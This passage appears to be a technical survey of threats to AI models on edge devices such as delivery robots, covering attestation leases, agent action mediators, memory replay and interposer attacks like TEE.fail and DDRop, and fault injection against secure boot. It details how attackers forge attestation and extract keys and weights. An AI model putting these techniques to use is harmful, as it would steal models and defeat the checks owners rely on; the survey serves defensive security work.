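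Robot makers could adopt signed statements of ownership. Bronk and colleagues list fleet managers among the possible signers, although their format covers only Intel's server TEEs. A signed statement could prove that a robot belongs to a particular customer and was not reported as sold, but it could not show whether the customer had opened the robot. Proof of location is useful in the cloud because data centers have guards, but a delivery robot operates without them.

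### Premises that the customer owns

More companies now have reason to run AI on their own premises. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft now offers Foundry Local, its software for running models locally, on customers' hardware as part of a package that includes offline AI. A machine on a customer's premises may be in a locked room with staff nearby, which makes it safer than a robot on the pavement. But the customer controls the room and the staff, so they may not protect the model from the customer if someone else owns it.

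Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) covers AI that runs on a customer's own premises. In the cloud, separate companies own and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the model weights, but on its own premises the customer operates more of these layers and has to verify them. Microsoft warns that attackers may have physical access to the devices. Its guidance also covers vehicles and retail spaces, so there is no sharp boundary between enterprise premises and the field.

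Microsoft distinguishes theft at rest, when an attacker takes stored files and keys, from theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds them decrypted. Before anyone releases weights, credentials or data to a machine, a verifier should check whether the machine and its running software are trustworthy, which attestation addresses. It should also check whether the model, the tool descriptions and the other components come from a trustworthy source, which requires a signed record of their build and delivery. Both checks are necessary because either the machine or the model can be compromised while the other is sound.

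The approval should also expire. Microsoft treats the release of a secret as a renewable lease that ends when new evidence no longer matches the approved state. The lease limits how long a compromised machine can receive secrets, but an attacker who has already copied the weights still has them after it ends.

Disconnected sites make this harder, because they cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud. Microsoft advises them to do the checking and enforcement locally, to run risky operations only where the hardware can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence, and otherwise to postpone them or check again. A factory that runs offline for a month therefore has to choose between letting its agent stop when the lease expires and letting it continue on month-old evidence.

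Microsoft recommends using a mediator to limit what an agent can do with its access. The mediator is a fixed program outside the model that checks each proposed action against a policy and releases credentials only for approved ones. On the delivery robot, the model could propose opening the hatch, but the mediator would allow it only at the delivery address. Microsoft also recommends protecting and attesting the mediator, because anyone who can alter it can change the policy. Actions with serious or irreversible consequences need a further safeguard, such as independent approval or a physical interlock.

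Microsoft addresses physical attack itself in one sentence: "Physical controls address what measurement cannot see." The customer can apply this advice by locking the room, limiting who has keys and checking the machine for added hardware. These controls protect the customer's data well because the customer wants them to work, but they protect the publisher's model only as long as the customer is honest. Microsoft includes publishers who want to protect their models among those who rely on the evidence, yet a publisher that distrusts its customer cannot rely on the customer's locks. Such a publisher can keep the model in its own cloud, insist on hardware that resists tampering by the customer, or accept that a determined customer may copy the weights.

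### The owner, the thief and the passer-by

Attackers in the field want different things from the device. The delivery robot's maker and its customers have three main kinds to consider.

The owner may want to copy the model or remove restrictions. An owner who wants a copy threatens the weights, the system prompt and the agent's code, and can ruin the robot in the process because the copied weights will still be usable. The camera images and the customer's own credentials are not at risk from this owner, who already has them.

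An owner who wants to raise a robot's top speed or run other software on it needs the robot to keep working afterwards. If the robot depends on the manufacturer's server, it also has to keep passing attestation. The owner would therefore target the stored rules, the secure boot check and the attestation key. A small change can be enough. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of someone raising a pressure alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. A saboteur or a plant operator tired of false alarms might do this.

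Tamper seals do little against an owner who never has to show the device to anyone. But a manufacturer that leases its robots can inspect them when they come back and hold the customer to a contract, so the customer, like a cloud provider, has something to lose by tampering.

A thief may just want to sell the robot for parts. A thief who wants data threatens the secrets on that particular robot, such as stored camera images, delivery records in the agent's memory and the token for the depot's server. The token becomes useless once the owner notices the theft and cancels it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that operators be able to revoke a stolen device's access immediately and wipe the device remotely.

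Revocation is the more reliable of these two measures because it takes place on the depot's server, where the thief cannot prevent it. The wipe command has to reach the robot, so a thief can block it by keeping the robot offline. The security of the camera images and weights on the robot then depends on encryption and on how well the hardware protects the key. Tying the encryption to one device, as the Centre also recommends, adds little here, because this thief has the device as well as the file.

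A passer-by with a few minutes cannot take the robot to a laboratory, but can connect something to an exposed port, replace a removable part or leave a small device inside the casing. The attacker wants the robot to go back to work with its owner still trusting it. The attack therefore mainly threatens what the robot will see and do later: new camera images, fresh credentials, and the rules that limit its movements. The attacker may have practiced for months on an identical robot.

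Tamper evidence is most useful here because the owner wants to know about the intrusion and can take the robot out of service. A nightly seal check at the depot limits the passer-by's undetected access to a day. It also helps against a thief who takes the robot, alters it at a bench and returns it before anyone notices it is missing.

### Where the contrast is weaker

Some people can get physical access to a server even in a guarded data center. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists rogue technicians, administrators and contractors who could attach an interposer, as well as tampering during transport and physical access compelled by law enforcement. The paper's interposer takes minutes to install, and after that single visit the attacker works entirely in software. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system or hypervisor, which a cloud administrator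 may already have but an outsider would have to gain separately.

This weakens one of the data center's advantages, which is the limited time an intruder has inside. A few minutes is too short for an attack that needs days at a bench, but it may be enough to plant a prepared device. An attacker can also avoid entering the building by tampering with hardware in the supply chain. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers who built an earlier interposer considered attacks on memory modules during manufacturing or shipping realistic.

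An attacker may not need to touch the provider's server. Researchers at TU Berlin extracted keys from AMD's server processors with a hardware fault, and AMD responded that the attack required physical access to a server. Robert Buhren, one of the researchers, argued in TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* that any processor of the same family would do, so a malicious administrator could buy one elsewhere and use its keys against machines in the data center. The data center's guards could not prevent the extraction because it would happen off-site.

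Some field devices are better protected than a delivery robot. A controller at a road junction or a computer at a mobile phone mast may be in a locked steel cabinet with an alarm on the door. The cabinet keeps out most passers-by, and the alarm alerts the operator if anyone gets in. This protection does nothing against a person with the key, so it is more useful to an operator protecting its own data than to a supplier protecting a model from that operator.

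Memory may be harder to tap on a small device. Server memory modules plug into sockets, and the interposers in these attacks fit between the socket and the module. Phones and many compact computers, including the Jetson Thor, have memory chips soldered to the board, so there is no socket for an interposer. This probably prevents a quick attack with a ready-made server interposer, but it is less of an obstacle to an owner who can work slowly at a bench and replace a board that breaks.

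De Meulemeester and colleagues say users of everyday laptops and phones need not worry about DDRop, because the attack targets server TEEs. They do not claim that soldered memory would withstand a similar attack. A TrustZone device may also have no memory encryption.

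## Can an attacker read or replay the device's memory?

An attacker who holds a device can read its memory if the chip leaves that memory unencrypted. Researchers have copied TrustZone memory out of a desk phone with a machine built from about $1,000 of parts. Encryption stops this, and NVIDIA's Jetson computers have it on by default. But the usual form of memory encryption doesn't stop an attacker from putting old contents back, and researchers have done this on servers with equipment that costs less than $200. Much less evidence exists about the soldered memory in edge devices.

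### Memory without encryption

A processor can hold only a small part of its data on its own chip. The rest is in the main memory, DRAM, which is on separate chips and stores each bit as an electric charge. An attacker can record data by tapping the wires between the processor and the DRAM. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker copies the memory shortly after power-off, before the charge fades. The charge lasts longer if the chips are cold.

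An attacker can pull the memory module out of a laptop and plug it into another machine. Edge devices usually have their memory chips soldered to the board, so Wu, Skipper and Cui (2023) adapted the attack in *Cryo-Mechanical RAM Content Extraction Against Modern Embedded Systems*, using a robot that freezes the chips, removes them from the device and presses them into a reader. If the data are spread over several chips, all of them must be removed at the same time.

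Hill reports in *Robot Steals RAM Data by Freezing Chips in Chilling Cybersecurity Demo* that the robot worked on two devices. The researchers recovered firmware from a Siemens industrial controller, although the manufacturer had encrypted it in storage. They also recovered the memory of the TrustZone secure world from a Cisco desk phone while that memory was in use. The parts cost under $1,000 according to *Ice Ice Baby*, the abstract of their REcon talk, and about $2,000 according to SoS-VO's *Robot Can Rip the Data Out of RAM Chips With Chilling Technology*.

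The phone had DDR3 memory, which is two generations old. According to *Cryo-Mechanical Memory Extraction Against Modern Embedded Systems*, a summary of the work, an attacker would need a more expensive reader for DDR4 and DDR5 chips. MITRE's *TID-109*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, lists the attack as a proof of concept.

If a device runs a language model without memory encryption, an attacker who takes the device apart and copies its memory could obtain the decrypted weights, which remain useful afterward.

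Memory encryption is the obvious defence, but many devices lack it. According to Hill, Ang Cui, one of the builders of the memory-reading robot, told The Register in 2023 that modern game consoles encrypt their memory and most everyday computers do not. The Jetson Orin and Thor encrypt their DRAM by default with AES-XTS, but without integrity protection. Someone who froze and removed the delivery robot's memory chips would therefore get ciphertext without the key, which would still be in the processor.

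A manufacturer also has to make sure the encryption stays on. In June 2026, Constantin reported in *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* that an AMD firmware update had silently disabled memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors, while the Pro versions kept it. AMD gave no reason. *ASUS beta BIOS updates restore Ryzen 9000 memory encryption* (Uko, 2026) describes how ASUS then released trial firmware that restored the feature on some boards, ahead of the July date AMD had set. A company that builds gateways around such a processor could lose the protection through a routine update and not notice, because the software runs as before.

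### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

The processor encrypts all data it writes to DRAM. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's server TEE, explains that the encryption engines in AMD's server chips are in the memory controllers. Data in the processor's caches stay unencrypted, because decrypting them at every access would be far too slow.

The engine mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same value produces different ciphertext at different addresses. At any one address, a given value produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. AES-XTS works this way in the Jetson computers and in current server TEEs.

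Suppose the delivery robot stores its speed limit at address 100. In this example, short invented codes stand for the ciphertext.

| Event | Speed limit | Ciphertext at address 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts work | 6 km/h | K7Q2 |
| The depot lowers the limit | 3 km/h | M9XA |
| The depot restores the limit | 6 km/h | K7Q2 |

Secrecy means that someone who reads the memory learns nothing about the value. AES-XTS mostly provides this, since K7Q2 does not reveal that the value is 6. But an attacker who sees K7Q2 return knows that the old limit is back, and one who has also watched the robot drive at 6 km/h while K7Q2 was in memory knows that it stands for 6.

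Integrity means that the processor detects if someone alters the memory. If the attacker replaces M9XA with a made-up code, it decrypts to an unpredictable number, and without an integrity check the processor accepts that number as the speed limit. A checksum computed with a secret key and stored beside the data would reveal the change, because the attacker cannot calculate a matching checksum without the key.

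Freshness means that the processor gets the latest value written. While the limit is 3 km/h, the attacker can write the old ciphertext K7Q2 back to address 100, where it decrypts correctly to 6. The checksum doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can record the old checksum with the old ciphertext and restore both.

The attacker in this last case doesn't need to break the cipher or know the key. According to *YAVIN* (2026), a design for computing inside memory chips, AES-XTS provides confidentiality but no integrity, freshness or replay protection. The robot's encryption therefore protects against someone who reads the memory once, but much less well against someone who can watch or write to it over time.

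### A tree of checksums

To detect old data, the processor needs a record that the attacker cannot roll back. On-chip memory is suitable but small, so designers use a tree of checksums that needs only a few bytes on the chip.

1. The processor computes a checksum over each 64-byte block of data, using a secret key, and stores the checksum in DRAM.
2. It gathers eight checksums into a new block and computes a checksum over that block. It repeats this step, level by level, until only a couple of checksums remain, and keeps those on the chip.
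3. When it reads data, it recomputes the checksums on the path from the data to the top and compares the result with the value on the chip.
4. When it writes data, it updates every checksum on the path.

An attacker who restores the old speed limit can also restore its old checksum. But each checksum in the tree covers the one below it, so the attacker would have to restore every checksum up to the top. The top checksum is inside the processor, where the attacker cannot change it, so the restored checksums won't match it.

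The protection takes up memory and slows reads and writes. With 8-byte checksums, a tree over the Jetson Thor's 128 GB would have ten levels in DRAM and take up about 18 GB, a seventh of the memory. One read could require ten more, although the processor can stop early if its cache already holds a verified checksum from the path. Writes are slower because each one changes every checksum on the path.

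The first version of Intel's SGX, for PCs, varied the encryption with every write and protected against replay. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these guarantees in the server version to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has since discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks on TEEs. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues write in their 2025 slides for *BadRAM*, an earlier memory attack, that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned strong memory cryptography.

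*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) describes counter mode, which addresses part of the problem. The chip derives a one-time pad from the address and a version number, then combines the pad with the data. A repeated value gets a new ciphertext because the version number has changed. Counter mode can also be fast, since the chip computes the pad while it waits for the memory, whereas simpler modes start decrypting only when the data arrive. But the version numbers also need protection against rollback, and if they are stored in DRAM, that again requires a tree or a similar structure.

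An AI model may need less of this protection than its size suggests. The weights make up most of the data and do not change while the model runs, so one version number on the chip could in principle cover all of them, with checksums to detect alteration. The processor would then need a full tree only for data that change, such as the KV cache, the credentials and the robot's rules.

Software can hide repeated values on a chip whose hardware does not. *Obelix* (2025), a software defence for TEEs, can place a counter next to each piece of data inside every encrypted block. With 16-byte blocks, a ciphertext then repeats only after at least 2^64 writes, but the data take up twice as much memory. That is acceptable for a few keys but impractical for a model that already fills gigabytes. The counter also does not prevent replay by itself, because an old block with its old counter still decrypts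 correctly.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection between the processor and the memory, which requires hardware changes. Its threat model covers attackers who watch or alter traffic on the memory bus and the module, but not those who open the chip packages. This threat model would match an attacker who has captured a device but lacks a laboratory.

### What the server attacks cost and broke

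Researchers have used interposers to test the missing guarantees on servers. WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks that only record memory traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop actively interfere with it.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | What it broke | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation | Physical access, control over when the protected program runs |
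| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation for Intel SGX and TDX, signing keys in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine | Physical access, control of the operating system |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | SGX memory, SEV-SNP attestation | Limited physical access, software on the server to use the redirected memory |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | TDX memory and attestation, with effects on SGX and SEV-SNP too | One brief visit, control of the operating system or hypervisor and the BIOS |

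Passive attacks have become much cheaper. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded which memory addresses a protected program used (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Those addresses cross the bus unencrypted even when the data are encrypted. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand measuring equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

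*WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues) both exploited repeated ciphertext. Signing code often processes a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a table. Because the table is small, the researchers could build a dictionary that links each entry to its ciphertext. They then watched which ciphertexts appeared during a signature. Each match revealed a few more bits of the secret number, from which they could calculate the signing key. In *TEE.fail*, a single signature was enough to extract an Intel attestation key.

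Chuang and colleagues could use that key to sign false reports for software that ran without TEE protection. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, and ran a language model's user interface outside the TEE while it appeared protected. An owner who sent confidential prompts to this service would have seen valid evidence that it was safe.

AMD added a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from a virtual machine with this feature by reading the ciphertext from the wires. They report that Intel cannot fix the encryption engine in existing processors with an update, and both vendors consider these attacks out of scope.

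Battering RAM is the successor to BadRAM, which required about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the memory module. BadRAM made two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker could reach protected data through the second address. Intel and AMD responded by checking for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that check and creates the duplicates afterwards. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, puts the interposer's cost at under 50 euros.

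The attacker can then copy ciphertext from a protected address and write it back later, or move it to another protected region. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, this lets the attacker read and write arbitrary SGX memory and produce false attestations for SEV-SNP virtual machines.

The method does not work on DDR5, which uses a different command format. DDRop, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, exploits the lack of freshness protection in another way. Its interposer makes the memory module discard a write. The processor does not detect this and later reads the old contents as if they were new.

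On Intel TDX, DDRop targets the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine may use. When the host provides memory for a new table, Intel's trusted firmware first writes empty entries into it. DDRop drops these writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server.

The researchers used this access to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50 percent chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory in readable form. They then restored the original ciphertext, so the machine kept running and its attestation showed nothing unusual. This attack worked only in TDX's default mode. In a second attack, which worked even in the stronger integrity mode, they gave their own malicious virtual machine the recorded start-up measurement of a legitimate one, so that it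 passed attestation.

The $159 is the per-unit cost of parts in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and development. Nine researchers from universities and Google worked on the attack, so the first unit cost far more than its parts. But the team has published the circuit designs and firmware, so later users can skip most of that work.

### What carries over to an edge device

The prices of the server attacks are not a reliable guide to the cost of attacking the delivery robot. All four interposers fit server memory modules, but the robot's memory is soldered. The server attacks also assume that the attacker controls both the software and the hardware. A thief who takes a robot with sound secure boot has access to the memory wires but doesn't control Linux. An owner who has found a flaw in the robot's software may have both.

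TEE.fail relied heavily on control of the server's software. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted there. They also emptied the processor's caches to force the data onto the bus, and controlled the protected program step by step to match its execution to their recordings. Without this control, an attacker would have to record more channels and wait for useful data to appear.

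A language model makes part of this easier for the attacker, because its weights are far too large for the caches and an ordinary model has to fetch nearly all of them from DRAM for each new word. If the memory is unencrypted, a tap that could record every channel at full speed would capture the whole model in the time it takes to generate a word or two. That tap would be harder to build than one that records a single slowed channel.

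If the memory is encrypted with AES-XTS, the dictionary method does not work well on weights, because a 16-byte block of weights has far too many possible values to list. Keys are more exposed, because the code that uses them often handles data with few possible values. An attacker might therefore learn the key that decrypts the stored model without needing to read the weights from DRAM. A designer can prevent this by keeping all work with keys in on-chip memory, which the secure world already has in small amounts. Memory is also harder to reach in small IoT devices whose microcontrollers have all their RAM built in, though NCC Group, a security company, points out that debug functions may offer another way to access it.

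Soldering alone is a weak barrier, since the cold-boot robot removed soldered chips. It does make it harder to tap a running device, because the attacker has to insert something between the chip and the board without disrupting the signals. In many phones, the memory is stacked on top of the processor, which leaves no wires between them exposed on the board.

The evidence for how much stacking helps is indirect. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), a review of published attacks, reports no known successful fault injection on stacked chips in modern phones and only two side-channel attacks. It attributes the difficulty partly to interference from the second chip. But those attacks do not tap the memory connection, so their scarcity is only weak evidence of how hard a tap would be.

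None of the four interposer attacks was tested on LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and in computers such as the Jetson Thor, so the cost of a replay attack on the robot is uncertain. Its memory encryption is known to lack freshness, and the main obstacle for an attacker is reaching the signals. Manufacturers should not assume that obstacle will last, because the cost of attacking servers fell quickly.

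### Arm's promise and Apple's exception

Future edge chips with CCA will not necessarily prevent these attacks, because Arm's baseline makes integrity and freshness checks optional. The baseline uses a new key at each boot, so an attacker cannot read frozen memory chips without getting the key out of the processor. But it does not require the ciphertext to change from one write to the next, so a CCA chip could still reveal when a value repeats.

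As with TDX, the host supplies the memory in which CCA's trusted firmware keeps the address tables of each protected virtual machine. This matters for replay because DDRop exploited a similar arrangement. De Meulemeester and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, so it remains open whether a similar attack would work on an Arm chip. Support for CCA doesn't imply protection against replay, so a robot maker who wants that protection has to ask the chip supplier for it specifically.

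Replay protection is feasible in a mass-market device. Apple documents it for the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that handles keys and face or fingerprint matching. An integrity tree protects the enclave's part of DRAM, and the top of the tree is in on-chip memory. The tree stays small because the enclave needs little memory. Apps and AI models on the main processor don't get this protection, so a designer who copied the approach would still have to decide which of an agent's data to put inside the enclave.

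An attacker can also replay old data in storage, which keeps its contents when the device is off. Some flash chips contain a counter that can only go up, so that the processor can recognise an old copy of its saved state. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an attack on this protection that uses a custom interposer on a laptop's flash chip. The researchers found that Winbond chips could leak the secret key that authenticates the counter, which lets an attacker forge its value. They also found flaws in how Intel and AMD use such chips, and AMD's flaw made the attack possible even with a sound flash chip.

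Researchers used the rollback to guess Windows Hello PINs by brute force. A robot that stores its speed limit or a list of cancelled credentials in flash has a similar weakness if its anti-rollback counter fails. An attacker could switch the robot off, restore an older copy of the flash and switch it back on, without tapping the DRAM.

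## Can a hardware fault get past secure boot and into the TEE?

Hardware faults have defeated secure boot on several commercial chips, including an NVIDIA chip used in cars and two MediaTek chips for tablets and phones. In one case the equipment cost less than $400. An attacker who gets past secure boot can choose the software that starts next, including the TEE's operating system. A fault rarely works on the first attempt, but someone who has captured a device can restart it and try again.

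### How a disturbance defeats a check

A processor computes correctly only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed, temperature and electromagnetic field. In each clock cycle, signals have to pass through a chain of transistors and settle before the chip stores the result. A brief drop in supply voltage slows the transistors, so the chip may store a value before the signals settle. The wrong value can corrupt a number or turn one instruction into another. If the new instruction has no effect, the processor has effectively skipped the original one.

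Secure boot is vulnerable because its outcome can depend on a single instruction. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified example of a signature check.

1. The start-up code loads the next stage from storage.
2. It verifies the signature and stores the result, which is 0 if the signature is invalid.
3. A branch instruction jumps to an error routine if the result is 0.
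4. The instruction after the branch starts the loaded software.

If an attacker has altered the software, step 2 produces a 0 and the processor should jump to the error routine. If a fault makes the processor skip the jump, it continues with the next instruction and starts the altered software, even though the cryptographic check detected the forgery. The attacker doesn't need the signing key or a programming error.

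Attackers can cause faults by changing a chip's voltage or clock, heating or cooling it, or exposing it to electromagnetic pulses. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) classes these methods as non-invasive because the chip's package stays closed. The attacker may still have to open the device and solder wires to its board. A laser can target a much smaller part of the chip, but the attacker usually has to expose the silicon first.

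### Why attackers target the boot stage

The boot ROM runs at the processor's highest privilege level. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* explains that even the circuits that keep the normal world out of secure memory get their settings during start-up. An attacker who controls an early boot stage can therefore replace the secure world's operating system or leave its memory open to Linux.

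On the delivery robot, the attacker's code might then use the attestation key to pass the server's check and obtain the model key.

The boot stage is also a convenient target because the same short sequence of instructions runs after every reset, and an attacker can retry the same fault each time. Once the system is running, it does many things at once, which makes a particular instruction harder to hit. The boot ROM can't be rewritten, so the manufacturer usually can't fix a weakness there in devices it has already sold.

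### Early attacks

Smart card makers were already defending against faults around 2000, and game consoles became a target later. Bittner and colleagues describe how hackers briefly disturbed the Xbox 360's reset signal to skip the signature check on its second boot stage. *Bypassing Secure Boot Using Fault Injection*, which Timmers presented at Black Hat Europe in 2016, illustrates the principle with a program that opens a door if a key is correct. A fault during that comparison makes the program open the door for the wrong key.

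The software attacks CLKSCREW (2017) and Plundervolt (2019) misused processors' power-saving settings. CLKSCREW changed them from the normal world of an Android phone, and Plundervolt lowered the voltage of Intel processors to corrupt computations inside SGX. Intel responded with updates that let computer makers lock software control of the voltage.

That fix does not stop an attacker with physical access to the circuit board. The processor sends its voltage requests to a separate regulator chip, and Bittner and colleagues point out that an attacker can misuse this connection if the designer has not protected it. They cite VoltPillager (2021), which attacked SGX through this connection.

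### NVIDIA's Tegra chips

The NVIDIA Tegra X1 chip in the Nintendo Switch normally hides its boot ROM once start-up moves to the next stage. Several researchers used a voltage glitch to skip the instruction that hides it, then read out the code and found a software flaw that let them run unsigned programs. Others used glitches to skip the signature check itself.

Bittner and colleagues wanted to know whether the next generation, the Tegra X2, had the same weakness. NVIDIA introduced the chip in 2016, and it went into Tesla's autopilot and into infotainment systems in Mercedes and Hyundai cars. It contains a hidden boot loader that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables with fuses before selling the chip. The loader accepts code over a serial connection and runs it with the highest privileges without checking for a signature. The only barrier to using it is a short routine that reads the fuses.

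The researchers disturbed the chip's power supply during this routine, and the hidden test loader started. They then extracted the entire boot ROM and the keys that decrypt the next boot stage. Normal start-up code makes those keys unreadable after use, but this loader left them readable.

The attack required cheap, readily available electronics and soldering on the circuit board. Starting the loader for the first time took about eight hours of automated attempts. Once the researchers had narrowed down the settings, they could start it in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two.

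The test used a Jetson TX2 computer module on a development board, not one in a car. But the fault occurs before the chip checks any software from the car or robot maker, so the maker's own secure boot would not prevent it.

The fault affects only one start-up, which is enough to copy keys or code. To keep running modified software, an owner could install a small circuit that repeats the fault each time the device starts. Commercial implants already do this in the Nintendo Switch. On a robot, such an implant could let the owner replace the manufacturer's speed limit with their own.

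NVIDIA reproduced the attack and confirmed that faults affect the Tegra X2 and earlier chips. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. NVIDIA had evidently known of some countermeasures for a while, because leaked source code for an updated Tegra X1 included most of the software measures that Bittner and colleagues recommend, such as checking a condition twice, though the X2 lacked them. NVIDIA's statement is only weak evidence about the delivery robot, because it dates from 2021, before the Jetson Thor, and the researchers did not test the newer chips.

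For devices already in use, NVIDIA suggested covering sensitive parts of the board with tough epoxy or metal shielding, which would slow an attacker down. Bittner and colleagues note that an attacker interested in a single device could still move the chip to a custom board.

### Two MediaTek chips, five years apart

NCC Group's *There's A Hole In Your SoC* (2020) describes a voltage attack on the MT8163V, a MediaTek chip in a popular tablet. An intern, Ilya Zhuravlev, did the work with guidance from a colleague. The equipment cost less than $400, including $325 for the main tool. Zhuravlev had to open the tablet, scratch off some of the board's coating and solder on a connector, but not remove any components.

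With tuned settings, the boot ROM accepted altered boot code in about 15 to 23 percent of attempts. The altered code ran and printed the contents of the boot ROM and the fuses. According to NCC Group, an attacker could also use it to load a modified TrustZone image, but the team did not demonstrate this. MediaTek said it planned to protect the boot ROM of an unnamed future chip against faults.

Tablet chips from that period are fairly simple by current standards. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* argued in 2021 that the fast, complex processors in newer phones made traditional fault attacks much harder. *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) tested this on the Dimensity 7300, a MediaTek phone chip made with a modern 4-nanometer process. It was published by Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency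 keys.

The researchers removed the phone's main board and placed a small coil above the processor. They targeted the boot ROM's diagnostic commands, which can read and write memory only at approved addresses. An electromagnetic pulse during the address check let them write to other addresses, and they used this to run their own code at the highest privilege level.

Each attempt had a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of success and took about a second. The project lasted from February to early May 2025 and used open-source tools that the laboratory had developed to attack simpler chips.

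That privilege level is above the secure world's operating system, so the attacker controls what software the TEE starts with. The attacker still may not be able to read every secret on the phone immediately, because the encryption of a user's files may also depend on a passcode.

MediaTek replied that electromagnetic attacks are out of scope for this chip, which it designed for consumer products and did not specifically harden against such attacks. It recommended that makers of products with higher security requirements add their own countermeasures. A robot maker who chooses a consumer chip because it is cheap and powerful would therefore have to add this protection itself. Ledger, whose products contain secure elements, uses the result to argue for them, but MediaTek did not dispute the attack.

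Ledger's researchers also found a MediaTek flaw that became public in March 2026. Android Authority treats it as a separate problem that manufacturers can patch.

### Faults in the storage chip

A fault in the storage chip can also undermine secure boot. Many flash chips have a small protected area that accepts only writes with a valid authentication code, and the TEE usually holds the key for this code. Devices use the area to store data that an attacker must not change, such as the counter that prevents a return to old firmware.

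Fukami and Buurke (2025), in *Keyless Entry*, used electromagnetic pulses to make a storage chip accept a write without the key. The attack worked on two of the three Samsung chips they tested and did not damage other data. They first read the chips' firmware and studied how it authenticated writes, then carried out the attack with commercially available tools. Each chip was in an adapter during the attack, so an attacker would have to remove it from the device first.

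The effect depends on what the manufacturer stores in the protected area. Some devices use it to record whether the boot loader is locked. An attacker who changes that record could install a modified Android system, which gives control of the normal world but not the TEE. Changing a version counter could be more serious for the TEE, because secure boot might then accept an old release with a known flaw.

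### A chip with defences against faults

The RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that costs about a dollar, is far too small to run a language model, but chips like it often control motors or provide the root of trust for a larger computer. The RP2350 includes a version of TrustZone, secure boot and several defences against faults. Glitch detectors reset the chip when they sense a disturbance, and a helper circuit adds random delays and checks that the program follows the expected sequence.

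Raspberry Pi released the chip in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from its one-time-programmable memory. Nobody claimed the prize in the first month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that it then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

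Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, present all five attacks, and their *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* lists the equipment.

| Attack by | Equipment | Result | Fixed in the A4 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage tools, modified chip | Turned disabled processor cores and debugging back on | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Voltage tools | Ran unsigned code through the USB boot loader | Yes |
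| Kévin Courdesses | Laser, modified chip | Got unsigned firmware past the signature check | Yes |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic tools | Read protected memory after two faults in one start-up | Yes |
| IOActive | Focused ion beam | Read stored bits in combined pairs | No |

IOActive's method reads the memory cells under a microscope instead of injecting a fault. The other four attacks show ways around defences. The slides by Muench and colleagues explain that Muench's attack exploited a difference in clock speed. Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock, but the USB boot loader runs on a slower one. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers affect only a small area, and IOActive points out that the chip has just four detectors, so a local fault may not reach any of them.

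Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its detectors and the cost of laser attacks. Hextree found that, at their highest setting, the detectors caught many voltage glitches but missed enough that an attack was still feasible. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi announced a new revision of the chip in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. The revision corrected the weaknesses behind the four fault attacks and added more defences to the boot ROM.

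Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on this improved revision. The researchers had turned on secure boot, permanently disabled debugging and set the glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity. They opened the back of the chip's package and found the circuit that can override the debugging lock, using a microscope that detects the faint light transistors emit when they switch. They then changed that circuit's state with laser pulses at two nearby positions.

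The attackers gained debugger access to the secure world and used it to read a secret from the one-time-programmable memory. The debugger bypasses the signature check, so they did not have to defeat it. The attack required destructive preparation of the chip and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment.

Espressif introduced the ESP32 V3 with fault countermeasures after attacks on earlier versions, but Delvaux and colleagues (2024) bypassed the chip's secure boot and flash encryption with a single electromagnetic glitch. Nozomi Networks' *Building the Perfect Victim* (2026) shows that voltage glitches on Nordic's nRF52840, a wireless chip for IoT devices, can also expose the keys that identify a device.

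### Why a low success rate is enough

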